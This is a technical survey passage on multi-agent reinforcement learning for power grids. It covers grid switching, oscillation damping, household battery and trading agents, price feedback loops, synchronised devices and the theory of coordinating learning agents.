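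After switching a line or a substation, an agent has to wait before switching it again, so it cannot immediately undo a mistake. An overloaded line may trip during the wait, and the episode ends if the grid splits into islands. Early in training, when actions are mostly random, the grid often reaches states from which it cannot recover, so the agents see little of normal operation.

These reasons fit the results, but no experiment removes them one at a time. *RL2Grid* provides a partial check with single-agent tests, in which one agent observed the whole grid and chose from just 50 actions. The agent still scored no more than 0.28 on 118 substations. This suggests that large action sets and poor coordination are not the whole explanation, although the 50 actions may not have included the ones the grid needed.

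Tree search simulates actions before taking them, which is useful when agents cannot undo their mistakes. Zetto and colleagues tested it on only 14 substations, but a tree-search controller also won one of the 2022 competitions. Tree search needs a fast model of the entire grid when it chooses an action, and an agent that observes only its own zone does not have the data to run one.

### What the simulator leaves out

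*MARL2GRID-TR* computes the steady-state power flow after each step. Marchesini and colleagues note that it omits fast transients, the detailed behaviour of inverters and protection relays, some restrictions on what operators can switch, and explicit N−1 checks. Random line faults can't replace those checks, because a policy can score well if the dangerous fault doesn't occur during the test, while N−1 requires the grid to withstand any single fault at every step. For example, the three parallel lines with 80 megawatts each would pass any test in which no line tripped.

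The simulator also allows more time to respond to overloads than the two Balkan cascades did. A simulated line trips only after more than three steps above its limit, so the agents have at least 15 minutes to react. At Ernestinovo, the transformers and the Serbian line tripped within seconds of the coupler. In another way, the simulator is stricter than reality. Marchesini and colleagues note in *RL2Grid* that real operators try to prevent overheating at all costs and would rarely leave an overload alone until the line trips.

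The step from one layout to the next also matters on a real grid. When a breaker opens, voltages and generator outputs jump and then swing before they settle, and a large jump in electrical power strains a generator's shaft. Changing several lines means passing through intermediate layouts, some of which may overload lines that are within their limits both before and after the change. Han and colleagues therefore treat the order of the switches as a separate optimisation problem. Their method adjusts controllable equipment between switches and runs the best few sequences through a detailed dynamic simulation before choosing one. A steady-flow simulator does not model these swings, and the reward of an agent in one does not penalise layouts that are hard to reach.

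### Safe flows and poorly damped swings

A grid whose line flows are safe can still have a stability problem. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026) make this point in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* about the competition agents, whose training considered overloads but not stability. Their experiment uses a much smaller grid, with nine buses and three generators, and a single agent that can switch lines, redispatch generators and adjust voltage settings.

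At each step they check the flows twice, once for the grid as it is and once with each line removed in turn, which is the explicit N−1 check that *MARL2GRID-TR* lacks. They also calculate how quickly oscillations between the generators die away. Near a steady state, an oscillation grows or shrinks at a rate $\sigma$ and swings with angular frequency $\omega$. Its damping ratio is

$$\zeta = \frac{-\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\omega^2}}$$

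A negative damping ratio means that the oscillation grows. The reward includes the damping ratio of the least damped oscillation and penalties for overloads and the cost of actions. The weights make a five-percentage-point increase in damping worth as much as avoiding two overloads in the N−1 check.

Three controllers were tested on 500 load patterns that had not appeared in training. One was trained on both overloads and damping, another was trained only on overloads, and the third acted only when a line was overloaded or would be after a fault. Both trained types kept overloads negligible, but the agents trained only on overloads ended with much less damping. Those agents used redispatch, while the agents also trained on damping used the voltage settings.

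In the episode with the largest damping, the agent that considered both goals reached a damping ratio of 15.4%, which makes each swing about 62% smaller than the previous one. The controller that mostly waited reached 7.8%, which makes each swing about 39% smaller. The researchers also simulated short circuits at the final settings of 20 episodes. In all 20, the better-damped grid withstood a longer fault before a generator fell out of step.

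These results show that settings with safe flows can differ a good deal in how well they withstand a disturbance. However, they include no case in which safe flows led to instability, and the short-circuit comparison was with the waiting controller, not the agent trained on overloads alone. The grid is also small, and training one agent took about 15 hours.

Optimising for damping alone carries risks. Before the Iberian blackout of April 2025, operators took steps to reduce poorly damped oscillations. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues' summary of the official investigation, those steps appear to have contributed to the rapid voltage rise that followed.

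## Household agents: shifting demand and trading power

A home agent works for one household, whereas the agents that switch lines and redispatch generators all work for one grid operator. The home agent is usually rewarded for lowering its household's electricity bill. It does this mostly by moving demand to cheaper hours, using a battery, a car charger or a heat pump, and in some designs it also sells power to the neighbours. A single home hardly affects the grid, but many home agents follow the same prices, so they tend to act at the same time. Their electricity bills don't account for how much power the street's cable can carry.

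### What a home agent does

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Automated Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading*, simulated eight Australian homes with simple agents. Each agent goes through four steps every hour.

1. It reads four numbers: the home's demand minus its solar output, the energy in the battery, the utility's selling price, and the price the utility pays for exports. Other designs add forecasts of prices, demand and solar output.
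2. It chooses how fast to charge or discharge the battery, as a fraction of the 2-kilowatt maximum, and a price at which it will trade with the neighbours.
3. The simulator limits the battery command to what the battery can physically do, adds the result to the home's own demand, and settles the trades.
4. The agent receives its reward, which is minus the bill for that hour.

In this simulation, a kilowatt-hour costs $0.08 at night, $0.13 during the day and $0.18 from 17:00 to 20:00, and exports earn $0.04. The battery loses 5% on charging and 5% on discharging, so a kilowatt-hour bought at night for 8 cents replaces about 0.9 kilowatt-hours in the evening, worth 16 cents. A kilowatt-hour of surplus solar power earns 4 cents if exported and saves 16 cents if stored until evening. When the battery charges from the grid, the reward for that hour is lower than if the agent had done nothing,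 and the saving comes half a day later.

An agent that controls heating or car charging could cut the bill sharply by leaving the house cold and the car empty. Its reward needs a second term:

$$r_t = -\text{bill}_t - w\,d_t$$

Here $d_t$ measures discomfort in that hour, for example the number of degrees by which a room is outside the range the residents accept, and $w$ is the price the designer puts on it. Running a 2-kilowatt heat pump for an hour at the evening price costs $0.36. If $w$ is $0.10 per degree-hour, the agent will switch the pump off whenever this causes less than 3.6 degree-hours of cold. If $w$ is $1, it will accept only 0.36 degree-hours. Few households could say which value of $w$ matches their preferences.

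### Learning to bid

In peer-to-peer trading, households with surplus power sell it to neighbours instead of to the utility. A common way to match buyers and sellers is the double auction, in which both submit prices. The auctioneer pairs the highest bid with the lowest offer, sets the price halfway between them, and continues until the highest remaining bid is below the lowest remaining offer. The utility then buys any unsold power and supplies any unmet demand. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the utility sells at $0.13 and buys at $0.04.

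| Trader | Price per kWh | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | $0.12 | 2 kWh |
| Buyer 2 | $0.08 | 3 kWh |
| Buyer 3 | $0.07 | 2 kWh |
| Seller 1 | $0.06 | 4 kWh |
| Seller 2 | $0.10 | 2 kWh |
| Seller 3 | $0.12 | 1 kWh |

Buyer 1 gets 2 kilowatt-hours from Seller 1 at $0.09, and Buyer 2 gets Seller 1's other 2 at $0.07. The auction then stops because Buyer 2's bid of $0.08 is below Seller 2's offer of $0.10. Each kilowatt-hour traded locally saves the neighbourhood 9 cents, the gap between the utility's two prices, so the four traded kilowatt-hours save 36 cents. The bids determine both whether the traders get this saving and how they divide it. Buyers 2 and 3 still need 3 kilowatt-hours and Sellers 2 and 3 still have 3 to sell, but the sellers asked for more than the buyers bid. They deal with the utility instead and miss out on another 27 cents in savings.

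A good bid therefore depends on the other bids in that hour. Qiu and colleagues trained their agents with a critic that receives the agent's own data and the other traders' orders from the public order book, instead of the neighbours' private battery and demand readings. After training, each agent bids using its own four numbers.

| Eight homes | Traded locally | Traded with the utility | Total bill |
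|---|---|---|---|
| No local trading | – | 441.70 kWh | $38.32 |
| Random bids, batteries scheduled a day ahead | 31.74 kWh | 378.23 kWh | $35.47 |
| Trained agents | 65.42 kWh | 310.86 kWh | $30.78 |

The trained agents cut the bill by about 20% compared with no trading (the paper's text gives 16.69%, which does not match the bills it reports). Most of the difference from random bidding seems to come from the batteries. Homes without solar panels learned to wait for their neighbours' midday surplus instead of charging from the grid at night, while the random bidders kept to a battery schedule that ignored local trading. The comparison therefore shows the value of planning the battery and the bids together, not the value of better bids alone.

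*Multi-Agent Learning in Repeated Double-side Auctions for Peer-to-peer Energy Trading* used simpler learners called multi-armed bandits, which estimate the payoff of each option from repeated trials. Its numerical results suggest that such bidders can settle into a steady state. In the more recent *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon P2P Energy Trading among Self-Interested Microgrids* (2026), the bidders in the double auction are whole microgrids. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Joint Design of Low-Carbon P2P Market and Bidding Strategy* (2026) applies learning to the design of the market as well as to the bids.

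Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their eight-home simulation neglects the physical operation of the network, and they leave this to future work.

### A balanced trade that breaks the voltage limit

Suppose ten homes at the far end of a 400-volt feeder sell 5 kilowatts each, 50 in total, to buyers close to the substation. The line between them has a resistance of 0.2 ohms. Apart from about 3 kilowatts of losses in the line, supply equals demand, and the auctioneer's books balance. But the power has to flow back along the feeder, which raises the voltage at the far end by roughly

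$$\frac{RP}{V^2} = \frac{0.2 \times 50{,}000}{400^2} \approx 6\%$$

The usual limit is 5%, so the ten homes can export only about 40 kilowatts together.

If the buyers lived next door to the sellers, the power would not travel along the line and the voltage there would hardly change. An order book that lists only prices and quantities does not distinguish between the two trades. The voltage would rise by the same amount if the ten homes sold their 50 kilowatts to the utility instead. The local market makes the problem worse mainly by paying more for exports, which gives the homes a reason to discharge batteries that would otherwise have stayed idle.

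Buying the same amount of power is just as harmful. If ten homes at the far end buy 50 kilowatts in the evening to charge cars, the voltage there falls by about 6%. *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Expert Workflow for Real-Time P2P Energy Trading* (2025), which does model the network, argues that markets that ignore physical limits produce trades the grid cannot carry out.

### The price loop

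Prices can also destabilise a market when no line is overloaded. Suppose the wholesale price rises by €0.05 per megawatt-hour for each extra megawatt of demand, and each home cuts its demand by 0.1 kilowatts for each €1 on the price. The homes respond to the price of the previous period because it is the latest one they have. With $N$ homes,

$$p_t = a + 0.05\,D_t, \qquad D_{t+1} = D_0 - 0.0001\,N\,p_t$$

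where $p_t$ is the price, $D_t$ is demand in megawatts, and $a$ and $D_0$ are constants. Let $x_t$ be the distance of the price from the value at which it would stay put. Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$x_{t+1} = -\frac{N}{200{,}000}\,x_t$$

The minus sign means that a high price leads to a low one. With 100,000 homes, each price swing is half as large as the last, and with 300,000 homes, it is one and a half times as large.

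| Period | Price error with 100,000 homes | Price error with 300,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +€10.00 | +€10.00 |
| 1 | −€5.00 | −€15.00 |
| 2 | +€2.50 | +€22.50 |
| 3 | −€1.25 | −€33.75 |

In the larger group, a price that is €10 too high makes every home cut 1 kilowatt, 300 megawatts in total. The price then drops €15 below its steady value, and the homes use 450 megawatts too much. The swings grow until the homes have no more demand to shift. If each home can move at most 2 kilowatts either way, total demand eventually alternates between 600 megawatts too much and 600 too little. A test with a few thousand homes would not show this problem, just as testing the inverters alone would not show that they were unstable together.

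*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses this loop for general supply and demand curves. In its main model, the operator forecasts that demand will be the same as in the last period, sets the price at the cost of meeting that forecast, and passes it on to consumers. The market is stable if consumers' price elasticity (the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price) divided by producers' stays below 1 at every price, meaning that consumers always respond less strongly than producers. In the example above, producers supply an extra 20 megawatts for each €1, while 100,000 homes respond with 10 megawatts and 300,000 with 30, so the ratio is 0.5 with 100,000 homes and 1.5 with 300,000.

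For curved supply and demand, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a market that violates it will not necessarily oscillate. The risk of oscillation changes with the hour because supply curves usually get steeper as the cheap power stations reach full output. If the price rose by €0.20 per extra megawatt instead of €0.05, the limit in the example would fall from 200,000 homes to 50,000. Batteries and automatic controllers make demand more responsive, so Roozbehani and colleagues expect them to increase volatility.

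Their model assumes that lines never become congested, that reserves never run out, and that reserves cover any difference between forecast and actual demand at the normal cost. On a real grid, that difference is a physical imbalance. In the example with swings of 600 megawatts, the operator's forecast would be wrong by 1,200 megawatts in every period, and frequency reserves would have to make up for it. The wholesale markets of New England and California set real-time prices every five minutes, so such swings could build up within half an hour if retail prices directly followed wholesale prices.

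The loop is easy to damp in principle. If each of the 300,000 homes moves only halfway towards its new target in each period, an error shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, but the homes take longer to respond to a real shortage. A forecast that includes the homes' response would also help, but the operator would have to know how they respond.

### Many devices, one trigger

A fixed tariff has no feedback loop, but it can still synchronise devices. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 202 real electric cars in Alberta. The researchers kept 62 cars on a flat price. They paid the owners of another 70 cars 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 22:00 and 06:00 or between 10:00 and 14:00. Owners of the remaining 70 received the same payment at any hour but let a central program schedule their charging.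 Too few of the cars shared a real transformer for a test, so the researchers assigned them to imaginary transformers with ten cars each and added a typical household load.

The cheap hours worked as intended for the wider system, cutting overloads at peak times by about 70%. But overloads in the cheap hours rose by 133%, because many cars started charging together at 22:00. Over the whole day, the estimated overload rose by about a tenth under the cheap tariff, while central scheduling cut it by nearly half. Compared with the flat-price group, the highest demand on a transformer was on average 24% higher under the cheap tariff and 17% lower under central scheduling. The study used real cars and drivers but hypothetical transformers, and it did not model voltage.

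Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026) describes the same habit among American drivers, who generally schedule charging to begin soon after the expensive hours end. Learning agents could easily make the habit worse. A reward based on the bill is the same for a car that starts at 22:00 and one that starts at 01:00, as long as both finish before the cheap hours end. If a manufacturer installs one trained policy in every home, agents in identical situations will make the same arbitrary choice of start time.

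Heating can cause a related effect called a rebound peak. Suppose 10,000 heat pumps of 2 kilowatts each run half the time, at different moments, so together they draw about 10 megawatts. If a price spike makes them all pause for an hour, all the homes have cooled by the end. Nearly all the pumps then start at once, and demand jumps to about 20 megawatts.

The best-known case of synchronised devices involved fixed rules and no learning. From 2005 or 2006, German rules required solar panels and other generators on low-voltage networks to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Because high frequency means too much generation, the rule was harmless, even helpful, while solar power was rare. By 2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of it. On a sunny day, a frequency of 50.2 hertz could have disconnected around 9 gigawatts at once, according to the German economics ministry's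 page *Grid-related ancillary services*. Michael Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, put the worst case at 14 gigawatts. The European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, so a moderate surplus could quickly have become a severe shortage. Frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz during disturbances in 2003 and 2006.

A German government ordinance of July 2012 required distribution network operators to have about 400,000 solar systems adjusted by the end of 2014, and required the owners to cooperate. Most systems needed only new software or settings, but the estimated cost was €175 million, or around €440 per system. Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt. *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (pv magazine, 2014) reported that part of the work ran late because it involved so many grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.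 Clean Energy Wire explains that newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, which has been compulsory across Europe since 2018.

Besides the solar panels, the ministry found 27 gigawatts of wind, biomass and other small plants that would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, when the grid needs them most. All of these devices followed their rules. A learned policy could acquire a similar threshold, which would be harder to find in a neural network than in a published connection standard.

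### Simulated neighbourhoods

Much of the research on home agents uses CityLearn, an open simulator of groups of buildings with solar panels and storage. *CityLearn* (2020) introduced it together with a competition in which four teams used reinforcement learning to control four groups of nine buildings in different climates. The organisers scored the teams relative to a simple rule-based controller. *CityLearn v2* (2024) supports control by one central agent, independent agents or coordinated agents.

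The 2022 challenge asked contestants to run home batteries to reduce cost, carbon emissions and stress on the grid. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a thesis by one of the contestants, explains the scoring. Each measure was divided by its value without a battery, and half of the final score came from a test phase. One grid measure was how much the buildings' total power changed between time steps. This measure discourages synchronised behaviour, but it does not show whether any cable or transformer is overloaded.

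Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026) report in *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts* that the best solutions among more than 600 participants were all hybrids, and that those relying on reinforcement learning alone did worse. They ran their own comparison on 25 simulated homes in Vermont's cold climate, each with a heat pump, solar panels and a battery. The homes had to keep their total demand constant while staying between 20 and 24 °C. The learning agents trained on January and were tested on February. They all received the same reward, based on the error in total demand and the average discomfort.

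| Controller | Average error in total demand | Typical hourly error | Time outside comfort range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 42.3% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| Central optimiser with perfect forecasts | 8.8% | 56.7% | 24.8% |
| Independent learning agents | 24.8% | 61.5% | 17.5% |
| Agents with centralised training | 37.8% | 71.7% | 19.2% |
| Central control of batteries, learning agents for heating | 4.8% | 57.1% | 16.8% |

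Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the hybrid in the last row strikes the best balance. It does best on average demand, but in that average, hours above the target cancel hours below it. Every controller's typical hourly error is more than half of the target, so none of them held demand steady as intended. Centralised training did worse than independent learning here, perhaps because training lasted only 30 days. The simulation does not model voltages or line flows, so it cannot show whether holding total demand steady would overload part of the street.

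*CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) added limits on the power that each building may draw, in total and on each of the three phases of its connection. The simulator reduces requests that exceed a limit and records the difference, but it does not calculate the power flow between homes. The researchers tested it on a community of 17 members over one year, with rule-based controllers and no learning agents. A simple rule that responded to prices cut costs by 15% compared with normal operation but raised peak demand from 104.7 to 121.4 kilowatts. A more careful rule cut costs by 22% without raising the peak, but about 6% of cars left without their minimum charge, which a score based only on cost and peak demand would not show. Under normal operation, every car left with its minimum charge.

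They also show that longer time steps hide peaks in demand. They took one simulated year of demand, recorded every 15 seconds, and averaged it over longer intervals. The highest demand was 281.5 kilowatts in the original data, 188.2 with 15-minute steps and 96.8 with hourly steps. Qiu and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues both used hourly steps. A transformer can tolerate a short overload, so the 15-second peak overstates the problem for transformers, but voltage responds to demand immediately.

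Huang, Fan and colleagues did include the network in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*. They simulated four charging stations, each with ten chargers, on a 33-bus feeder in five-minute steps. Each station's agent observed the voltage and load at its own bus and the neighbouring ones, and training penalised voltages outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u.

| Training method | Energy cost per day | Average voltage violation (p.u.) | Unmet demand per car |
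|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | $133.50 | 0.0042 | 0.58 kWh |
| Multi-agent PPO | $140.60 | 0.0061 | 0.76 kWh |
| Multi-agent TD3 | $144.20 | 0.0078 | 0.88 kWh |
| Multi-agent soft actor-critic | $148.90 | 0.0093 | 1.12 kWh |

The researchers report that their method had 45% fewer voltage violations and 10% lower costs than representative alternatives. Compared with the best alternative, multi-agent PPO, it had 31% fewer violations and 5% lower costs. It was better on every measure, but some violations remained.

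| Study | What the controllers ran | Learning agents | Network limits in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 8 homes | Yes | None |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 25 homes | Some | None, only total demand |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 17 community members | No | Each building's own connection |
| Bailey and colleagues | 202 real cars | No | Capacity of imaginary transformers |
| Huang and colleagues | 40 chargers | Yes | Voltage on a 33-bus feeder |

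### Remedies and who bears the cost

The grid operator can charge for using a congested line. For the ten homes at the end of the feeder, a charge on exports would rise until they sent out no more than 40 kilowatts. It would have to cover all exports, because power sold to the utility raises the voltage just as much as power sold to a neighbour. The homes near the substation would pay nothing, although they differ from the ten only in location. Bailey and colleagues note that a price reflecting local limits would have to vary between households and over time, and they expect consumers and regulators to resist it. A charge based on the last period's congestion could also set off the price loop.

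A limit of 4 kilowatts per home is simpler. Like the fixed cap on the two sellers, it is safe but wasteful. When only five of the homes have power to sell, half of the feeder's export capacity goes unused. To let those five share the unused capacity, the operator, or a program acting for it, must know which homes want to export.

Randomised starts need no such information. Suppose ten cars each need three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts between 22:00 and 06:00. If all start at 22:00, they draw 70 kilowatts. If each starts at a random time between 22:00 and 03:00, the average load in the busiest hours is 42 kilowatts, although it will be higher on some nights. A central scheduler that can pause and restart the chargers can keep the load to 28 kilowatts. Random starts treat everyone alike over time, but a driver who has to leave unexpectedly at midnight may find the car uncharged.

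Central scheduling makes the best use of the cable but is the most demanding option for households, who have to share their charging data and hand control to another company. In an Alberta experiment, drivers overrode the schedule in fewer than 1% of cases. But 20 of the 70 centrally scheduled cars left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the group with cheap hours and 3 of 62 in the flat-price group. Nine of the 20 left because of a password problem between the scheduling app and Tesla's system, so we can't tell from these numbers how many people disliked the arrangement.

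Designers can also give all the agents in a neighbourhood a shared reward that includes the total load, which a meter at the transformer can measure without revealing individual households' use. But an agent that heats its home less to lower the total load makes its own residents uncomfortable, and some homes can bear more of this burden than others. Mohammadi and colleagues found large and persistent discomfort in some of the homes whose agents were trained centrally with a shared reward. Their central optimiser also spread the burden unevenly, because it repeatedly called on the same few homes.

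Local trading also benefits some households more than others. In the community Fonseca and colleagues simulated, all 17 members saved money, but the savings ranged from €69 to €526 a year. *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Peer-to-Peer Electricity Markets* (2025) tries to correct this kind of imbalance by using a large language model to guide the fairness part of the agents' rewards during training. Privacy is harder to protect. Qiu and colleagues keep each home's battery and demand readings private, but an hourly order to buy or sell still shows the household's net demand, and a long enough record of orders could show when its members are usually out.

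## Learning while other agents learn

A home battery that learns to charge at midday, when neighbours sell cheap solar power, helps raise the midday price for everyone else. If all the batteries on a street train at once, each adapts to prices that the others are about to change. Agents that control inverters, generators and substations face the same difficulty because they affect one another through voltages, frequency and line flows.

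### The moving target

When agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ and the other agents take actions $a_{-i}$, the physics of the grid fixes the probability of each next state $s'$. But agent $i$ controls only $a_i$. The probabilities it experiences are an average over what the others do:

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}} P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid o_j)$$

Here $\pi_j(a_j\mid o_j)$ is the probability that agent $j$ chooses $a_j$ when it observes $o_j$. The right side contains every policy except agent $i$'s own, so $P_i$ changes whenever another agent updates its policy, even though the physical grid stays the same.

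On the feeder with two inverters, an inverter that absorbs 0.05 per unit of reactive power lowers its own voltage by 0.02 and its neighbour's by 0.015. Suppose the neighbour does this in 10% of steps early in training. When the first inverter absorbs 0.05, its voltage then falls by 0.0215 on average. If the neighbour later does it in 90% of steps, the first inverter's voltage falls by 0.0335 on average after the same action, and the first agent's earlier estimate of its own effect is out of date.

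The convergence proofs for single-agent reinforcement learning assume fixed probabilities, so they do not cover an agent that learns while others are learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that single-agent methods are enough if the other agents stop learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, reports that agents that ignore the issue and learn independently may fail to converge in theory but can do well in practice. The grid studies are similarly mixed. In the simulated Vermont homes, for example, independent learners held total demand closer to its target than agents with centralised training.

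Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, proposed giving the critic every agent's action during training. Once all the actions are known, the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ don't depend on the agents' policies, so they stay fixed as the agents learn. Their algorithm, MADDPG, is no longer widely used, but its centralised critic has spread through the field, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes. The critic only partly solves the moving-target problem, because it also estimates future rewards, which depend on the other agents' changing policies.

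### Why partial observation makes planning so hard

A single controller that observes the whole state can find its best policy by working backwards from the last step, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that finding the best policies is far harder when two or more agents act on different observations.

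| Who decides | Difficulty of finding the best policy over a limited number of steps |
|---|---|
| One controller that observes the whole state | P-complete, solvable in polynomial time |
| One controller that observes part of the state | PSPACE-complete, exponential time with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents with different observations | NEXP-complete, provably not solvable in polynomial time and probably needing doubly exponential time |

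Even a small problem can have a very large number of possible policies. Suppose two agents each read "high" or "normal" voltage at ten steps and switch a device on or off after each reading. An agent does not observe the full state, so its best action may depend on all its past readings. There are 2,046 possible histories of readings over the ten steps, so each agent has $2^{2046}$ policies, and the number of policy pairs has 1,232 digits.

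The proof uses a puzzle with square tiles on an enormous board. Each of two agents is told one position and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. They can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole board, so finding perfect policies means solving the puzzle.

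This is a worst-case result about exact optima, and a good policy for a particular feeder may be easy to find. It explains why researchers settle for learning methods that don't guarantee the best policy. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is easier, though still NP-complete, if no agent's actions affect another's state or observations and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. Home batteries nearly meet the first condition because one battery's charge does not depend on its neighbour's, but inverters on the same feeder don't, because each changes the voltage that the others read.

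### Two inverters and one overvoltage

An agent cannot tell from a shared reward alone whether its own action helped. If 100 agents explore at random and affect the reward independently and about equally, each agent's choices account for only about 1% of the reward's variation. Learning is harder when the reward requires agreement. If ten agents each switch a device on half the time, and the team earns a reward only when all ten are on, about one trial in 1,000 earns a reward. Lowe and colleagues derive the same rate for a similar game, in which the chance that one trial moves the policies in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$ for $N$ agents.

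Coordinating even two agents can be difficult. Suppose solar export has raised the voltage at both inverters on the example feeder to 1.07 p.u., and each inverter can either absorb 0.2 p.u. of reactive power or do nothing. The reward penalises low voltage more than high voltage.

| | Inverter 2 does nothing | Inverter 2 absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Inverter 1 does nothing** | 1.07 and 1.07 p.u., reward −6 | 1.01 and 0.99 p.u., reward 0 |
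| **Inverter 1 absorbs** | 0.99 and 1.01 p.u., reward 0 | 0.93 and 0.93 p.u., reward −10 |

Exactly one inverter should act. But if both run the same policy and read the same voltage, they can differ only by chance. If each acts with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$-10p^2-6(1-p)^2$$

which is highest at $p=0.375$, where it equals −3.75. Even this best policy gets the right outcome only 47% of the time. Neither inverter acts in 39% of cases, and both act in 14%.

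Two agents with separate policies can do better by learning roles, with one always acting and the other never. An agent gains by acting only while the other acts less than 37.5% of the time. If both start out doing nothing and each switches to its best response at every update, both act, then both stop, and the reward alternates between −6 and −10. With small updates, any slight difference between the two policies grows until the roles are fixed. Which inverter acts then depends on chance during training, and if that inverter is later out of service, the other still does nothing.

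Graded actions remove the problem. If each inverter absorbs 0.1 per unit of reactive power, both voltages fall by 0.07 to exactly 1.00 per unit. The two inverters can run the same policy without communicating and still earn the full reward of 0, because their half-actions always add up to the right amount of reactive power. A random policy earns less because its reward is an average over good and bad outcomes.

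A circuit breaker is either open or closed. If opening either of two lines would relieve an overload but opening both would cut off a town, the substation agents need fixed roles, an order in which they act, or a way to exchange messages. Random choice works better with many small devices. If 1,000 heat pumps each switch on independently with probability 0.375, the number running is usually within about 4% of 375.

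### When nearby data is enough

An agent would have less to track if distant agents hardly affected it. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study networks in which an agent's next state depends only on its own action and on its own and its neighbours' current states. Let $Q_i$ be the total discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect. If the states and actions of agents up to $\kappa$ links away stay the same while those further away change in any way, then $Q_i$ changes by at most

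$$c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$$

where $c$ and $\rho$ are constants and $\rho$ is below 1. The reason is that influence travels one link per step. A change more than $\kappa$ links away needs at least $\kappa+1$ steps to reach agent $i$, and by then discounting has shrunk the rewards it can affect. This argument always gives $\rho=\gamma$, the discount factor.

Each critic can therefore use only data from within $\kappa$ links, with an error that shrinks as $\kappa$ grows. The agents exchange data with their neighbourhood during training and need no messages afterwards. But discounting alone gives a weak guarantee, since with $\gamma=0.99$ the bound takes about 300 links to fall to 5% of $c$. It falls much faster if disturbances die out quickly, because $\rho$ is then smaller than $\gamma$. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) gives another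 condition for faster decay, a bound on how strongly the agents interact.

Inverters on separate feeders hardly affect each other's voltage, because the substation holds its own voltage steady. On the same feeder, the effect of one inverter on another depends on how much of their paths to the substation they share, and it does not fade exponentially with distance. For example, on a single line of ten buses with 0.05 per unit of reactance in each segment from the substation outward, a unit of reactive power injected at the last bus changes the voltage there by 0.5. Injecting it at the fifth bus changes the last bus's voltage by 0.25, and injecting it at the first bus changes it by 0.05.

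Xu, Zheng and Qu (2023), in *A Scalable Network-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework*, applied the idea to simulated networks with 6 to 114 inverters, each acting every 0.025 seconds. With 114 agents, a critic for the whole system takes in 1,140 numbers, while one limited to direct neighbours takes in 54 on average. Training with the smaller critics did about as well for 6 and 54 agents and better for 84 and 114. Including neighbours two links away improved the result for 114 agents, but including those three links away made it worse because the larger inputs slowed learning. The theory is less well supported than the results, because Xu and colleagues justify the one-link-per-step assumption for a single step of numerical integration, and a control interval would normally contain many such steps.

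Effects on frequency do not fade with distance in the same way. *Global analysis of synchronization performance for power systems* (2019) defines the system's frequency as an average of the frequencies at all buses, weighted by the size of the machines there. In its model, the wires between buses do not affect how this average responds to a disturbance, so a megawatt from any agent has the same effect on the average, wherever the agent is. Reactive power can change frequency too. In detailed simulations for *Spatial Differences Analysis of Nodal Frequency Considering Frequency-Voltage Coupling* (2026), a sudden 500-megavar disturbance changed the frequency in a way that a model treating voltage and frequency separately did not reproduce. So as voltage agents learn, they can change the environment that frequency agents are learning in.

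Even so, a frequency agent may need little distant data. In a linear model of a 145-bus grid, *On the Optimal Control of Network LQR with Spatially-Exponential Decaying Structure* (2022) finds that the best controller gives exponentially less weight to measurements from further away, and that ignoring the distant ones worsens control only slightly. *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems* (2022) proves a similar decay for a class of systems that includes frequency control. This is plausible because the local frequency already reflects the balance of the whole grid. This decay does not ease the limit on the agents' total gain under delay, which depends on how many agents respond, near or far.

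### A system-wide gradient from one bus's own record

Dong and Cui found a case in which local data is exactly enough for learning. Each inverter uses the step-by-step rule from the voltage section with a straight-line policy, so it changes its reactive power by $-k_i\,\Delta v_i$ at each step. The inverters should choose their gains $k_i$ to minimise a cost for the whole feeder:

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta v(t)^\top X^{-1}\Delta v(t)+\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i k_i^2$$

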